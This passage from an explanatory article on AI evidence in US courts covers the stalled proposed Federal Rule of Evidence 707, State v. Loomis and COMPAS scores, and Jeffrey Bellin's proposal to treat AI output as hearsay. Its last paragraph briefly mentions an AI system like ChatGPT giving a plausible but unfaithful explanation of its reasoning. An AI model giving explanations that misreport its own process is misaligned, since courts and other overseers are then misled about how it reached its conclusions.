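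The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule. Many commenters had thought the term "machine-generated" too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already receiving AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

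In June, the committee above it also took no action and sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are moving towards shelving the project on AI rules.

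Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not protect the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to sentencing or bail decisions, where judges most often see reoffending scores. State courts have their own rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided that they received written warnings, including one that the developer kept secret how it weighed the factors.

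#### Treating AI output as hearsay

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different way to close the gap, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He makes the proposal in an article for the *Harvard Law Review*, whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). In his example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally exclude the testimony. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, because the hearsay rule has many exceptions.

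The advisory committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI evidence. According to Furman, the rule is meant to make parties bring the original speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies that the hearsay framework already deals with other people, the most complex machines of all, and is surprisingly well suited to sorting AI evidence.

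Under Bellin's proposal, a persuasive self-explanation from ChatGPT would probably not help the officer. Its reasons for suspecting the defendant would also be statements by an AI system, so they would need a hearsay exception just as its conclusion would. A court could therefore exclude a plausible but unfaithful explanation without testing whether it was faithful. But if the explanation fell within an exception, the hearsay rule alone would not ensure that it matched the model's process.
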